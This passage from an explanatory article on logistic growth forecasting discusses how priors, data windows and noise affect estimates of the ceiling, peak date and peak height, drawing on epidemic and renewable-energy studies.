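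A better choice of parameters can help. The web tutorial *Fitting logistic models to initial data* notes that fitting early data becomes even harder when the ceiling also affects the parameters for growth rate and inflection point. Replacing L with ln L straightens most of the bend in the ridge, since ln L = ln A + k t0. Using A, k and 1/L helps more, because the data determine A and k fairly well and the unbounded arm of the ridge shrinks to a short interval between 0 and the reciprocal of the last reading.

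A contributor to the Stan forum thread *Difficulties with logistic population growth model* suggests another version, which replaces the ceiling with the height of the curve at the midpoint of the observed period. If t_m is that midpoint and y_m the height there, the curve becomes

y = y_m (1 + exp(k(t0 − t_m))) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The data constrain y_m whether or not they include the plateau. In the four-reading example, the midpoint of the readings is at −3.5, where the true height is 2.9. The curves with a ceiling of 50, a ceiling of 100 and no ceiling differ at that point by at most about 2%.

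This version also needs a prior that keeps the inflection point reasonably near the data. A related thread, *Hierarchical Gompertz model*, warns that if much of the posterior for the inflection point lies outside the observed period, that part comes almost entirely from the prior, and the true date may be much further away. The forum advises reading such a result as "midpoint not reached by the data" and drawing no conclusion about its date.

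Changing the parameters makes the posterior easier to compute but doesn't make the data more informative, and it can change the prior without the forecaster noticing. As the table showed, a prior that is flat in L is not flat in ln L or 1/L. In the midpoint version, a flat prior on t0 is nearly flat in ln L when t0 is far in the future, because moving the midpoint later by one doubling time doubles the ceiling. Without an upper limit on t0, the posterior is again improper.

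### Whether Bayesian forecasts have done better

*A forecasting comparison of classical and Bayesian methods for modelling logistic diffusion* (Bewley and Griffiths, 2001) tests both methods by fitting three variants of the logistic curve to annual data on the spread of music compact discs in twelve countries. The Bayesian forecasts were more accurate, and the width and asymmetry of their intervals matched the outcomes better.

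The point forecasts were the medians of the predictive distributions. The median is a sensible choice when the upper tail is long, because the tail affects it less than the mean. In the four-reading example, under the prior flat in ln L, raising the cut-off from 100 to 1,000 times the true ceiling raises the posterior median from 4.9 to 14 times the true ceiling, and the mean from 16 to 117 times. Under the prior flat in 1/L, the posterior is proper and its median is 0.70, but its mean is infinite.

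An early series rules out low ceilings much more firmly than high ones. A classical interval of the estimate plus or minus two standard errors doesn't reflect this, because it extends equally far in both directions. An interval that follows the posterior can extend further above the estimate than below it. It is less clear how far the result applies to other products, since the twelve series describe the same product and probably have much in common. In a follow-up with the same kind of data, *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market* (Bewley and Griffiths, 2003) compared twelve specifications and three sample sizes, focusing on how assumptions about the noise affect the estimated ceiling.

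More recent evidence from epidemics is mixed. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared Bayesian estimation with least squares in models that track people through stages of infection, using two simulated epidemics and historical ones, including the 1918 influenza in San Francisco and the plague in Bombay. Bayesian forecasts, particularly with uniform priors, tended to be more accurate early in an epidemic. In the historical epidemics, least squares did well after the peak, and no method was best throughout.

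In the first simulation, the uniform priors for the main rates covered the same range that least squares was allowed to search, from 0 to 25, so they gave the Bayesian method no better initial guess at those rates. But the Bayesian forecasts averaged over all the curves that fit the data, while least squares started from the best one. When the data used for fitting ended just past the peak, the Bayesian intervals contained every observation from the next ten days, and the least-squares intervals contained few or none.

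Even so, all the methods had difficulty forecasting 30 days ahead from only the first 50 days of data. Karami and colleagues also supplied the methods with the population size, information that many forecasters of growth lack. It caps the number of cases and so removes the endless upper tail.

### Checking the prior before and after the fit

Parameters such as L and k are hard to judge one at a time. A prior predictive check turns the prior into growth curves, which people can compare with what they know:

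1. Draw a few hundred combinations of L, k and t0 from the prior, without using the data to be fitted.
2. Calculate the whole curve for each combination, up to the last date the forecast is meant to cover, and add noise of the expected size.
3. Plot the curves and count how many contradict known facts, for example by exceeding the population or by completing their growth in a week.
4. If many do, change the prior and repeat the check. If none of the curves comes near outcomes that experts consider possible, the prior is too narrow.

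Suppose that the ceiling of 100 in the four-reading example stands for 100,000 eventual buyers of an appliance, in a city of 200,000 households that each need at most one. Consider priors that begin at the last reading and end at 100 times the true ceiling. Under the prior flat in ln L, 58% of the curves end above the number of households. Under the prior flat in L, 98% do. If the forecaster cuts the first of these priors off at 200, the posterior's 95th percentile falls from about 7,300 to about 184, with exactly the same readings. (Sources of such limits are the subject of "Using evidence from outside the series".)

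A uniform prior on a parameter can favour some curve shapes over others, even though it seems to express ignorance, so it helps to look at the curves it implies. Bornkamp (2011) gives an example in *Functional Uniform Priors for Nonlinear Modelling*, using the declining curve exp(−θx) with x between 0 and 10 and a uniform prior for θ from 0 to 5. When he plotted the curves at evenly spaced percentiles of this prior, most of them dropped almost immediately towards zero. He proposes priors that spread probability evenly over the shapes of the curves instead of over the parameter values.

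A prior can pass the check and still not be enough for a useful forecast. *Beyond data* (2025) gives the example of coral regrowth, where physical limits might confine the ceiling to between 60% and 80% of the reef's area. Even when the prior includes all such knowledge, the forecasts can be too uncertain to have much value until observations narrow them.

A prior sensitivity analysis shows which conclusions would hold under a different prior. The forecaster refits the same data under several defensible priors, varying both the scale on which the prior is flat and its upper limit. Comparing the lower end, median and upper end of the resulting intervals separately is more informative than comparing one best estimate. If the upper end rises in step with the prior's limit, as in the table, the prior is setting it rather than the data, and the forecaster should report the limit along with the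 interval. Plotting the prior and posterior together also reveals this, because the two have the same shape wherever the data contributed nothing.

Bornkamp's clinical example shows that this step can be necessary even with a large sample. In a trial of a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, 369 patients received a placebo or one of four doses. He fitted a curve that rises towards a maximum effect and put a uniform prior on the dose that gives half that effect. The prior needed explicit bounds because the posterior might otherwise have been improper. It favoured nearly straight lines, and so did the posterior, although straight lines did not fit the responses well. Under his alternative prior, with the same bounds, the curve fitted better at every dose.

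In a sensitivity analysis, some forecasts will change little with the prior even when the estimated ceiling changes a lot. The rival curves fitted to the four readings give similar values one unit of time after the last reading, so even a prior that puts much of its probability on enormous ceilings can change the forecast for that date only slightly. Three units later the curves are far apart, and the forecast depends heavily on the prior.

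## How the uncertainty narrows as the curve matures

In the invented example, a forecaster with four readings up to 12% maturity could estimate the growth rate k to within 6%, but the ceiling L only to within a factor of about four. The table shows how the standard error of ln L falls as the fitting window grows, if the forecaster keeps taking one reading per unit of time (1/k) with the same 5% relative noise. The figures were calculated for this example from the Fisher information formulas and are not published results.

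| Maturity at last reading | Number of readings | Standard error of ln L, A and k known | Standard error of ln L, all three estimated | 95% range: true ceiling times or divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 16 |
| 27% | 5 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.086 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 73% | 7 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 9 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 1.08 |

From the first row to the last, the standard error of L falls by a factor of 36, while that of k falls only from 6% to 1.7%. The two columns of standard errors also get closer together. Having to estimate A and k removes 92% of the information about L at 12% maturity, 73% at the inflection point and only 34% at 95% maturity.

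Doubling the noise doubles every standard error and squares the factor in the last column. With 10% noise, the range at 27% maturity therefore extends by a factor of 5.3 in each direction.

The range in the first row is only a rough guide, because it is symmetric, whereas the four readings set no upper limit on the ceiling. A likelihood-ratio test gives a better range. At the 95% level, it keeps every ceiling whose best-fitting curve has at least 15% of the highest likelihood. If the readings fall exactly on the true curve, the test at 27% maturity keeps ceilings from about 0.55 to about 8 times the true value. The symmetric range is 0.43 to 2.3 times the true value, so its upper end is far too low. At the inflection point the two methods nearly agree, with the test giving 0.75 to 1.5 times the true ceiling and the symmetric range 0.72 to 1.4.

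### Fast gains before the inflection point, slower gains after it

Before the inflection point, the standard error of the estimated ceiling, L, shrinks almost exponentially with time. Adding the fifth reading reduces it by a factor of 3.3, and adding the sixth reduces it by a further factor of 2.6. Far below the ceiling, maturity grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, which makes each new reading more sensitive to L. A longer window also makes it easier to tell the bend in the series from a slightly different slope.

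This pace can't continue, because maturity cannot exceed 100%. The seventh reading halves the standard error, the eighth divides it by 1.6 and the ninth by 1.4. On the plateau, each further reading measures L directly with 5% noise, so the gains follow the square-root rule. Halving the standard error from its value at 95% maturity takes about five more readings, and halving it again takes about twenty more.

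Readings taken on the plateau measure the ceiling directly, so the earlier windows can also be compared with them. The nine readings up to 95% maturity give about as much information about the ceiling as 1.7 plateau readings. The six up to the inflection point together give about a tenth as much as one plateau reading, and the four up to 12% maturity give about an eight-hundredth as much.

Going from 12% to 27% maturity takes one more reading and one more unit of time. To get the same improvement without waiting, the forecaster would need about eleven independent readings at each of the four earlier dates, or 44 in all. But the wait is long when growth is slow. One unit of time is less than two hours for yeast and two years for a product with a growth rate of 0.5 per year. For that product, going from the first row of the table to the third takes four years, and by then half the eventual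 buyers have already bought.

### A simulated epidemic

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, measured the same narrowing by simulation. They summarise the uncertainty in each parameter with an index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two ends of its 95% interval:

index = log₁₀(upper end / lower end)

An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower end, and an index of 0.1 means the upper end is 26% higher than the lower end. They call a parameter poorly constrained if its index is 1 or more, and tightly constrained if it is below 0.1. The index does not depend on the units and is the same for L as for 1/L. The five rows of the table above have indices of 2.4, 0.72, 0.28, 0.14 and 0.07.

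One of their models is a generalised logistic curve for the cumulative number of cases C:

C' = r C^p (1 − C/K)

K is the ceiling on total cases, r is the growth rate, and an exponent p below 1 makes early growth slower than exponential. The simulated outbreak starts with 6 cases, with K set to 20,000, r to 0.16 per day and p to 0.98. New cases peak around day 57. Total cases reach about 0.6% of the ceiling by day 20, 28% by day 50 and 60% by day 60.

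For each of three noise models, they repeated the following procedure 500 times:

1. Simulate daily new cases and add noise. The first noise model is Poisson, with a variance equal to the expected count. The other two are negative binomial, with 6 and 11 times that variance.
2. Fit r, p and K to the first 20, 30, and so on up to 90 days.
3. For each window, generate 300 artificial series from the fitted curve and refit the model to each one. This is a parametric bootstrap.
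4. Take the middle 95% of the refitted values as the interval for each parameter, and compute its index.

The paper's supplement gives these results for K, whose true value is 20,000.

| Noise variance | Typical interval for K after 20 days | Median index after 20 days | First window with a median index below 1 | Intervals containing the true K after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the expected count | 13,000 to 992,000 | 1.89 | 50 days | 76% |
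| 6 times the expected count | 73,000 to 958,000 | 1.11 | 60 days | 87% |
| 11 times the expected count | 74,000 to 962,000 | 1.11 | 60 days | 42% |

In the series with the least noise, the index for the ceiling K first drops below 1 at day 50, when the outbreak is at about 28% of its ceiling. In the worked example, this happens between 12% and 27% of the ceiling. In the two noisier series, it happens at day 60, just after the peak. The index for the growth rate r drops below 1 much sooner, at day 20 under the first two noise models and day 30 under the third.

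At day 20, the noisier series unexpectedly have the lower index, probably because the fitting program could search for K only between 10 and 1,000,000. The typical estimates, between 686,000 and 967,000, are far above the true value and not far below the upper limit. Many refits probably ended close to that limit, which would make the interval look narrow. Karami and colleagues warn that the index can partly reflect such limits.

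Both of the noisier intervals also miss the true ceiling by a factor of more than three, so an interval from a short window can be wide and still exclude the true value. The bootstrap can make this worse because it generates its artificial series from the fitted curve. If that curve has a ceiling of 700,000, the refitted ceilings vary around 700,000 and may never come near 20,000.

Under the two noisier models, the uncertainty about K did not always fall as the window grew. The index could rise when growth began to slow, and it dropped sharply once the window included enough days after the peak. The uncertainty cannot rise in the worked example, because an extra reading never reduces the Fisher information, so the rise probably comes from how the intervals are computed. When the slowdown is barely visible, some refits may estimate a ceiling near the true one while others still approach the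 upper limit, and the interval then spans both groups.

The values for day 90 need more caution. The median index for K is then below 0.00002, which corresponds to an interval less than one case wide. Noisy data cannot support such precision. With Poisson noise and a total of 20,000 cases, Fisher information puts the standard error of K at about 120 cases or more, even for a forecaster who knows r and p. The bootstrap intervals for K did not reach 90% coverage at any window, although a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. One possible explanation is that the fitting program hardly moved K from one refit to the next. Whatever the cause, the paper is better evidence for when the ceiling starts to become visible than for how precisely it can eventually be known. (Other causes of poor coverage are the subject of "Why computed intervals are often too narrow".)

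Karami and colleagues also applied the index to daily influenza cases in San Francisco in 1918, using windows of 20 to 63 days. The index for the growth rate fell from 0.19 to 0.056 under negative binomial noise and from 0.143 to 0.014 under Poisson noise, though it did not fall at every step. This analysis does not test how uncertain the ceiling, K, is early on, because the researchers allowed K to vary only between 28,310 and 30,000. Within that range, the index for K cannot exceed 0.025, whatever the data. They based the range on the size of the whole epidemic, which a forecaster on day 20 would not have known.

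More data did not help with every parameter. The researchers also fitted the same epidemic with a model that tracks people through stages of infection and allows for unreported cases. Under negative binomial noise, the interval for the model's recovery rate still included zero at 63 days, which made the index infinite.

### Look-up tables for logistic fits

Long before this index, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis produced tables that let a forecaster look up the uncertainty in L, k and t0 without running a simulation. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), they fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data under various conditions. To use the tables, a forecaster needs the share of the curve that the data cover, the error of each data point and the desired level of confidence.

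They also gave a rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the uncertainty in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates the rule with 95% confidence and gives the number of fits as 40,000. The two versions are not equivalent, since if the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of ±20% at 90% confidence becomes about ±24% at 95%.

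The worked example gives a less favourable result. With 10% noise and six readings up to the inflection point, the 90% range runs from the true ceiling divided by 1.7 to the true ceiling multiplied by 1.7. Reducing that factor to 1.2 would take about fifty independent readings over the same period. The number of readings is missing from both the rule of thumb and the description of the tables that Modis contributed to the review *Forecasting* (2020). So the rule may suit a long monthly series but be far too optimistic for a product with six years of annual sales.

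*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies the tables to monthly figures for crude oil produced in the United States by the traditional method. The data cover 85% of the fitted curve, and the stated uncertainty in the ceiling is ±2.8% at 95% confidence. In the worked example, the range is still about ±8% at 95% maturity. The number of readings may explain this difference too, since the worked example has only nine. Decades of monthly data could justify ±2.8% if the errors were independent, but errors in a running total usually are not, because an unusually high month raises every later total.

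Ten years after Modis forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, his forecast was 18% too low. Fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, so he had fitted the curve several times with different weights on the data and kept the highest ceiling. He attributes the miss to bad luck and notes that 18% was less than the expected error at 95% confidence. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but one outcome can't show whether the tables are accurate.

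### Is a third of the ceiling enough?

Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, proposed a rule for when to trust a fitted curve. They divided the fitted ceiling by the latest case count and considered a forecast reliable once this ratio, R, fell below 3, meaning that the count had passed a third of the fitted ceiling.

They derived the rule from regional outbreaks in China that had already ended, so they knew the true final numbers. For each region, they fitted the curve to the first 10 days, then the first 11, and so on to the end of the series. (Their curve is a logistic in the logarithm of time, which makes early growth follow a power of t instead of an exponential.) At around day 10, the fitted ceiling was usually 10 to 50 times too high. Over the following 10 to 20 days it fell towards the true value. Once that early phase was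 over, they found:

| Ratio R of fitted ceiling to latest count | Error in the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Far above 3 | Too high by a factor of 5 to 30, or more |
| Between 2 and 3 | Too high by at most a factor of 2 |
| 2 | Too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Below 2 | Moderate |

This rule would be sensible if R were calculated from the true ceiling. Interpolating in the worked example gives a 95% range of slightly less than a factor of two in each direction at a third of the ceiling, similar to what Tátrai and Várallyay found in China. But while an outbreak is still growing, the forecaster has to use the fitted ceiling, which is the number the rule is supposed to check. If the fitted ceiling is far too low, R is small and the forecast wrongly looks reliable.

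Their own forecasts from data up to 27 March 2020 show the problem. For the United States, the fitted ceiling was 272,177 cases and R was 2.68. By their criteria, that ceiling could be too high by at most a factor of two. But it was much too low, and the country passed a million reported cases before the end of April. For Brazil, the fitted ceiling was 5,288 and R was 1.55, which put the forecast in the most reliable group, but the country passed a million cases in June.

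These failures don't show that the calculations for China were wrong. Tátrai and Várallyay state that their forecasts assume unchanged testing and social behaviour, and both changed during 2020, so the ceiling itself may have moved. But R did not indicate this either, and the finished Chinese outbreaks could not have shown the risk, because the researchers excluded regions where a second wave broke the pattern.

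The rule can mislead even when the curve is exactly logistic and nothing changes. Suppose a forecaster repeats the four-reading example many times with new noise. The true maturity at the last reading is always 12%, so R should be about 8. Yet in roughly one series in ten, the fitted ceiling would be less than three times the last reading, and the forecaster would accept a ceiling nearly two thirds too low. In about a quarter of the series, the best fit would have no ceiling.

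Sandberg and colleagues found a pattern that makes such mistakes more likely. They simulated an outbreak person by person and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the real inflection point, around time 20, the estimated one tended to stay close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so R equals 2 when that point is today. A forecaster following the rule could therefore accept one fitted curve after another while the outbreak was still in its early phase.

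R does not have to fall steadily, either. In Hungary it rose for a time as more data came in, because the fitted ceiling grew faster than the number of cases. Tátrai and Várallyay regard such a rise as normal and as a sign that the forecast will soon become reliable. It is hard to tell whether that is true in general from outbreaks that were still under way.

A forecaster can avoid relying on one fitted ceiling by working out the whole range of maturities that the data allow. Dividing the latest reading by each end of the interval for L gives the two ends of that range. In the worked example, using the likelihood-ratio test and readings that fall exactly on the true curve, the 95% ranges are:

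| True maturity at last reading | Maturities compatible with the readings |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0% to 42% |
| 27% | 3% to 49% |
| 50% | 34% to 67% |

At 27% maturity, the forecaster cannot tell whether growth has barely begun or is almost half over. With this noise and frequency of readings, the lower end of the range passes one third only when true maturity reaches about one half, so the forecaster cannot be confident that growth has passed a third of its ceiling until about the inflection point. More precise or more frequent readings would make this possible earlier.

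## Forecasting the peak: its date, its height and the end of growth

Hospitals and manufacturers often care less about the final total than about when the busiest period will come, how busy it will be and when it will be over. An uncertain ceiling L affects these three forecasts differently. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the peak by only a little more than three doubling times but makes it ten times as high.

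### How the ceiling affects each target

The date follows from the equation ln[y/(L − y)] = k(t − t0), where y is the latest reading and t its time. Solving for the inflection point gives

t0 = t + (1/k) ln(L/y − 1)

The second term is the wait until the peak. While y is far below L, subtracting 1 hardly matters, so doubling L lengthens the wait by about (ln 2)/k, which is one early doubling time. Doubling L also doubles the peak's height, kL/4.

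A logistic curve never quite stops growing, so the end needs a definition. Suppose growth counts as over when new units per period fall below some small number c. Long after the peak, new units are about kL exp(−k(t − t0)), and they reach c at

t_end ≈ t0 + (1/k) ln(kL/c)

Doubling the ceiling now delays the end by two doubling times, one through t0 and one through the logarithm. If the end is instead when the quantity reaches 99% of its ceiling, it comes 4.6/k after the peak whatever L is, so doubling L delays it by only one doubling time, through t0.

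The table shows the differences for the invented example with four readings, which stop at 12% of the true ceiling of 100. For each ceiling, A (the scale of the early exponential) and k take the values that best fit the readings. Time is in units of 1/k, where k is the true curve's value, and growth counts as over when it falls below 1 per unit of time.

| Ceiling | Wait from last reading to peak | Height of peak | Wait from last reading to end of growth |
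|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 13 | 4.9 |
| 100 (true) | 2.0 | 25 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 49 | 8.2 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 97 | 9.7 |

Across an eightfold range of ceilings, the date of the peak varies by 2.5 units of time. For an epidemic that doubles every three days, that is about eleven days, which a hospital could plan around. For a product with a growth rate of 0.5 per year, it is five years. The height of the peak varies more than sevenfold in both cases. Because a curve with no ceiling fits these readings almost as well as the true one, a forecast of the date also has to allow for a peak far in the future.

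Estimates of the peak's date and height both become more precise as the observation window grows. In the example, the standard error of the date falls from 1.7 units of time at 12% maturity to 0.57 at 27% and 0.26 at the inflection point. At the same three stages, the standard error of the height falls from a factor of 3.9 to 1.5 and then 1.16.

### Why the next few values are easier to forecast

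Far below the ceiling, an error of d in the growth rate k multiplies a forecast h periods ahead by exp(dh). If cases grow at 0.20 per day and a forecaster estimates 0.22, the forecast will be 15% too high after one week, 75% too high after four weeks and about three times the true value after eight. Forecasting twice as far ahead with the same relative error requires an estimate of k that is twice as precise.

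The ceiling matters even less at first. A forecaster can estimate the current proportional growth rate, k(1 − u), from recent readings without separating k from the maturity u, and could assume that this rate will continue. The rate actually falls, but gradually, so the resulting error initially grows with the square of h. Starting from 12% maturity, a forecast that ignores the ceiling is 1.5% too high after half a unit of time, 7% after one unit and 39% after two, and it is more than twice the true value after three.

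In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases that their consortium had made between July 2020 and December 2022. Their score, which works roughly like a relative error, averaged 0.18 for forecasts up to a week ahead, then 0.29, 0.40 and 0.50 for the second, third and fourth weeks. A constant error d in the growth rate would produce this steady rise of about 0.1 per week, because it adds dh to the logarithm of a forecast at horizon h. Daily noise and reporting delays probably account for much of the error in the first week.

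### Would Spain's first wave peak at all?

In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied forecasts of the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. They defined the peak as the day with the most active cases, not the most new cases. They started from the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead) people. They added a group of susceptible people in confinement, who cannot catch the disease. People enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, for instance because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules.

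If β is the infection rate and r the combined rate of recovery and death, active cases at first grow at the rate β − r. Confinement reduces the share of people who can catch the disease, and as long as few have had it, the growth rate declines towards

βp/(p + q) − r

If this final rate is negative, active cases peak and then decline. If it is positive, they keep growing exponentially, only more slowly, until the disease runs out of people to infect. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown alone does not reveal which outcome is coming. When confinement does produce a peak, the time from the start of confinement to the peak is

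t_max = [1/(p + q)] ln[βq/(r(p + q) − βp)]

Near the threshold between the two outcomes, the denominator r(p + q) − βp approaches zero, so small changes in the parameters greatly shift the date of the peak. The median estimates for Spain were β = 0.425, q = 0.062 and r = 0.021 per day. With these values, the peak comes after 54 days if 0.1% of confined people leave confinement each day, after 62 days if 0.2% do and after 87 days if 0.3% do. At 0.4%, confinement never produces a peak. The median estimate of p, the daily rate of leaving confinement, was 0.7%.

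Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official figures for 1 to 29 March 2020. They dated confinement from 11 March, when schools and universities closed, three days before the strict lockdown. Their Bayesian fit used active cases together with daily recoveries and deaths. The priors were uniform, from 0 to 1 per day for β and r and from 0 to 5 per day for p and q.

The fitted curve matched the past data well, but its 95% predictive interval ranged from the epidemic flattening to continued exponential growth. The posterior probability that confinement would produce a peak was 26%. Even when the researchers assumed a peak, its possible dates varied widely.

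Active cases peaked around 18 April. That doesn't refute the 26%, because the forecast assumed the measures in place at the last observation, on 29 March, and the next day Spain also closed all non-essential businesses.

The end date of the epidemic was still uncertain after the peak had passed. The researchers refitted the model to data up to 18 April and again up to 9 May. The fits looked much tighter, but the observations departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. The researchers defined the end as the day confirmed cases first fell below 1,000, and the possible dates spanned about three months, centred on the end of October. A second wave began in Spain that summer, so the forecast no longer applied.

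Castro and colleagues compare forecasting an epidemic's peak to forecasting the weather. Small differences grow into large ones in both, although epidemics grow exponentially and are not chaotic. The researchers therefore recommend giving the probabilities of different outcomes instead of a single date. They also warn governments against postponing stronger measures just because growth has slowed.

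### How much depends on the model and the lockdown

The 74% probability of growth without a peak depends on the confinement model. An ordinary logistic curve cannot describe an epidemic that slows without stopping, because any slowdown in the curve leads to a ceiling. The nearest equivalent is a ceiling too high to distinguish from infinity with the available data.

The probability of a peak also depends on the priors. At the median values of β and r, confinement produces a peak only if p is less than about a nineteenth of q. When p and q have the same uniform prior, the probability of this is 2.6% before any data are included. The Spanish data therefore raised the probability of a peak considerably, and with a prior that favored more effective lockdowns, it could have ended well above 26%. Castro and colleagues tried other priors, which they considered less realistic, and found the predictions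 less consistent.

They report that the uncertainty persists even with complete, noise-free data simulated from their model. In that simulation confinement failed to stop growth, yet the fit still gave a 3% chance that it would succeed, along with a wide range of possible trajectories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fit had to estimate the size of the noise and its prior kept that estimate above zero. With thirty daily values, the estimate would be about 2.6% even if the curve passed exactly through every point. The test therefore shows that errors of a few per cent are enough to spread the forecasts widely.

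For comparison, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, used the plain SIR model to simulate outbreaks without a lockdown. They calculated how many times more probable the true value of each quantity became as daily observations accumulated. In their main example, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable after five days. The peak's date and height took longer, but both were more than 20 times as probable by the time the outbreak peaked, while the final size remained poorly known.

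So the peak is hard to forecast early even when nobody intervenes, although in the plain model an outbreak that takes off always peaks. The setting was also favourable, with little noise and priors that limited the range of every rate. Smaller and slower outbreaks were harder to learn about, even though they gave more days of data before the peak.

The logistic curve has no such gap between peak height and final size, because its peak height is kL/4, where L is the final size. In an SIR model, the final size also depends on how quickly people recover, which becomes visible mainly during the decline. *Likelihood-based estimation and prediction for a measles outbreak in Samoa* (2021) includes a similar simulation without interventions. As the data window grew, the error in the predicted course fell smoothly, while the errors in the parameters changed distinctly once the data passed the turning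 point.

### Real epidemics before and after the peak

Moss and colleagues evaluated weekly forecasts that the Australian government received, which combined two to four models. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high. From one week before the peak to one week after it, they tended to be too high, because the models continued a rise that was ending or had ended. Reporting delays made this worse by hiding the most recent cases.

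The forecasts performed worst during the first Omicron wave, in early 2022, when they consistently put the peaks about two weeks too late and their intervals were too narrow. Moss and colleagues attribute this partly to school holidays, which reduced mixing, and to rapid changes in the share of infections that tests detected. The forecasts still helped governments worried about staff shortages and food supplies, because they predicted that cases would start falling within weeks.

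In *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations*, Theng, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrospectively forecast the 2007 equine influenza outbreak in four regions of Australia, using the data available three, five and seven weeks after its detection.

| Region | Forecast at 3 weeks | Forecast at 5 weeks | Forecast at 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Before the peak, far too high | Peak poorly fitted, somewhat too high | Accurate and narrower |
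| Central Coast, Maitland and Newcastle | Very uncertain | Before the peak, far too high | Before the peak, far too high |
| Tamworth | Very uncertain | Peak poorly fitted, somewhat too high | Peak poorly fitted, somewhat too high |
| Hunter Valley | Very uncertain | Improving | Accurate and narrower |

Forecasts were too high in six of the twelve cases, and in five of those six the predicted peak was also too late. When the peak had not yet formed, the observed case counts fell well below the 95% interval. In the Sydney region, repeating the latest count was more accurate on average than the model for forecasts more than about half a week ahead.

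Control measures also make these forecasts hard to judge. The authorities banned horse movements as soon as they detected the disease, but the model did not explicitly represent the ban. Theng and colleagues suggest that the high forecasts plausibly describe what could have happened without the controls. That may be right, but it also means the outbreak cannot be used to test how accurate the model would have been with the controls included.

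Other studies also found overestimates around the peak. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* compared several models on epidemics in London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Those that let growth continue unchecked, or slowed it too gradually, predicted far too many cases before and around the peak. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* found that one model of COVID-19 hospital demand in the United States often overestimated the peak's height, even after the peak had passed. But the Australian forecasts were usually too low a few weeks before the peak, so a forecaster can't correct for the bias by always lowering the estimate.

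Recognising a peak also takes time. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a logistic curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The second phase reached its turning point on 24 May, and the method could detect it a week later, on 31 May. The estimated ceiling rose from 223 cases with data up to 25 May to 271 with data up to 29 May, then settled near 249 in early June. The interval for the first estimate, 200 to 247, ended just below 249.

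Forecasts of the peak's date become useful before forecasts of its height, as the formulas suggest. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) tested this on hospitals in Santiago, Chile. At every hospital, the method could forecast the date at least two weeks ahead, but its forecasts of the height became reliable only after alerts for the epidemic's acceleration and inflection.

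In *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a study of Hong Kong, the best method placed the peak within a week of the true date in 78% of forecasts made one week ahead and 57% of those made four weeks ahead. Influenza recurs, so earlier seasons indicate what a normal peak looks like, but forecasters of a new disease or product have no such record.

### Maximum growth as a target for wind and solar power

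Energy researchers have partly avoided having to estimate the ceiling by reporting a technology's maximum growth rate, G. This is the height of the peak, kL/4, in percentage points of electricity supply per year. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* describes a 2021 analysis by Aleh Cherp and colleagues that uses G and assumes that wind and solar power follow an S-curve in each country. Its successor, *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, also uses G.

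Jakhmola and colleagues prefer G because the estimated ceiling often shifts substantially as new data arrive. The estimate of G depends little on which S-curve the forecaster fits, and for several technologies its distribution across countries has been stable over time. G is also easy to compare with a policy goal. In their baseline scenario, onshore wind in Europe grows by at most about 1.3 percentage points a year, while a scenario that meets climate targets through early acceleration requires about 1.8.

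Before the inflection point, the peak's height, G, is about as hard to forecast as the ceiling, L. In the four-reading example, extended to the inflection point, the standard error is 14% for G and 16% for L. G becomes easier to estimate than L after that point, when the data include the fastest growth but the ceiling still lies ahead. Jakhmola and colleagues therefore estimate G only in countries that have passed an inflection point. To project global growth, they simulate thousands of worlds in which countries adopt a technology at different times, then train an algorithm to infer the global curve from incomplete national ones.

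They tested this method, PROLONG, by using only data up to 2015 to project the global shares for 2023:

| Share of global electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve fitted to global data | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential curve fitted to global data | 13% | 12% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

The logistic projection of solar power's share was less than a third of the actual share, and the exponential projection was more than double it. PROLONG came much closer, but its developers already knew the outcome when they designed it, unlike anyone making a forecast in 2015.

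A peak in growth is not always final. In many countries, annual additions of wind or solar power reached a maximum, slowed and then picked up again, often after a change in policy. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, growth was faster after the slowdown than before it. A logistic curve fitted during the first slowdown would have shown capacity nearing its ceiling.

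## Why early fits of product adoption put the ceiling too low

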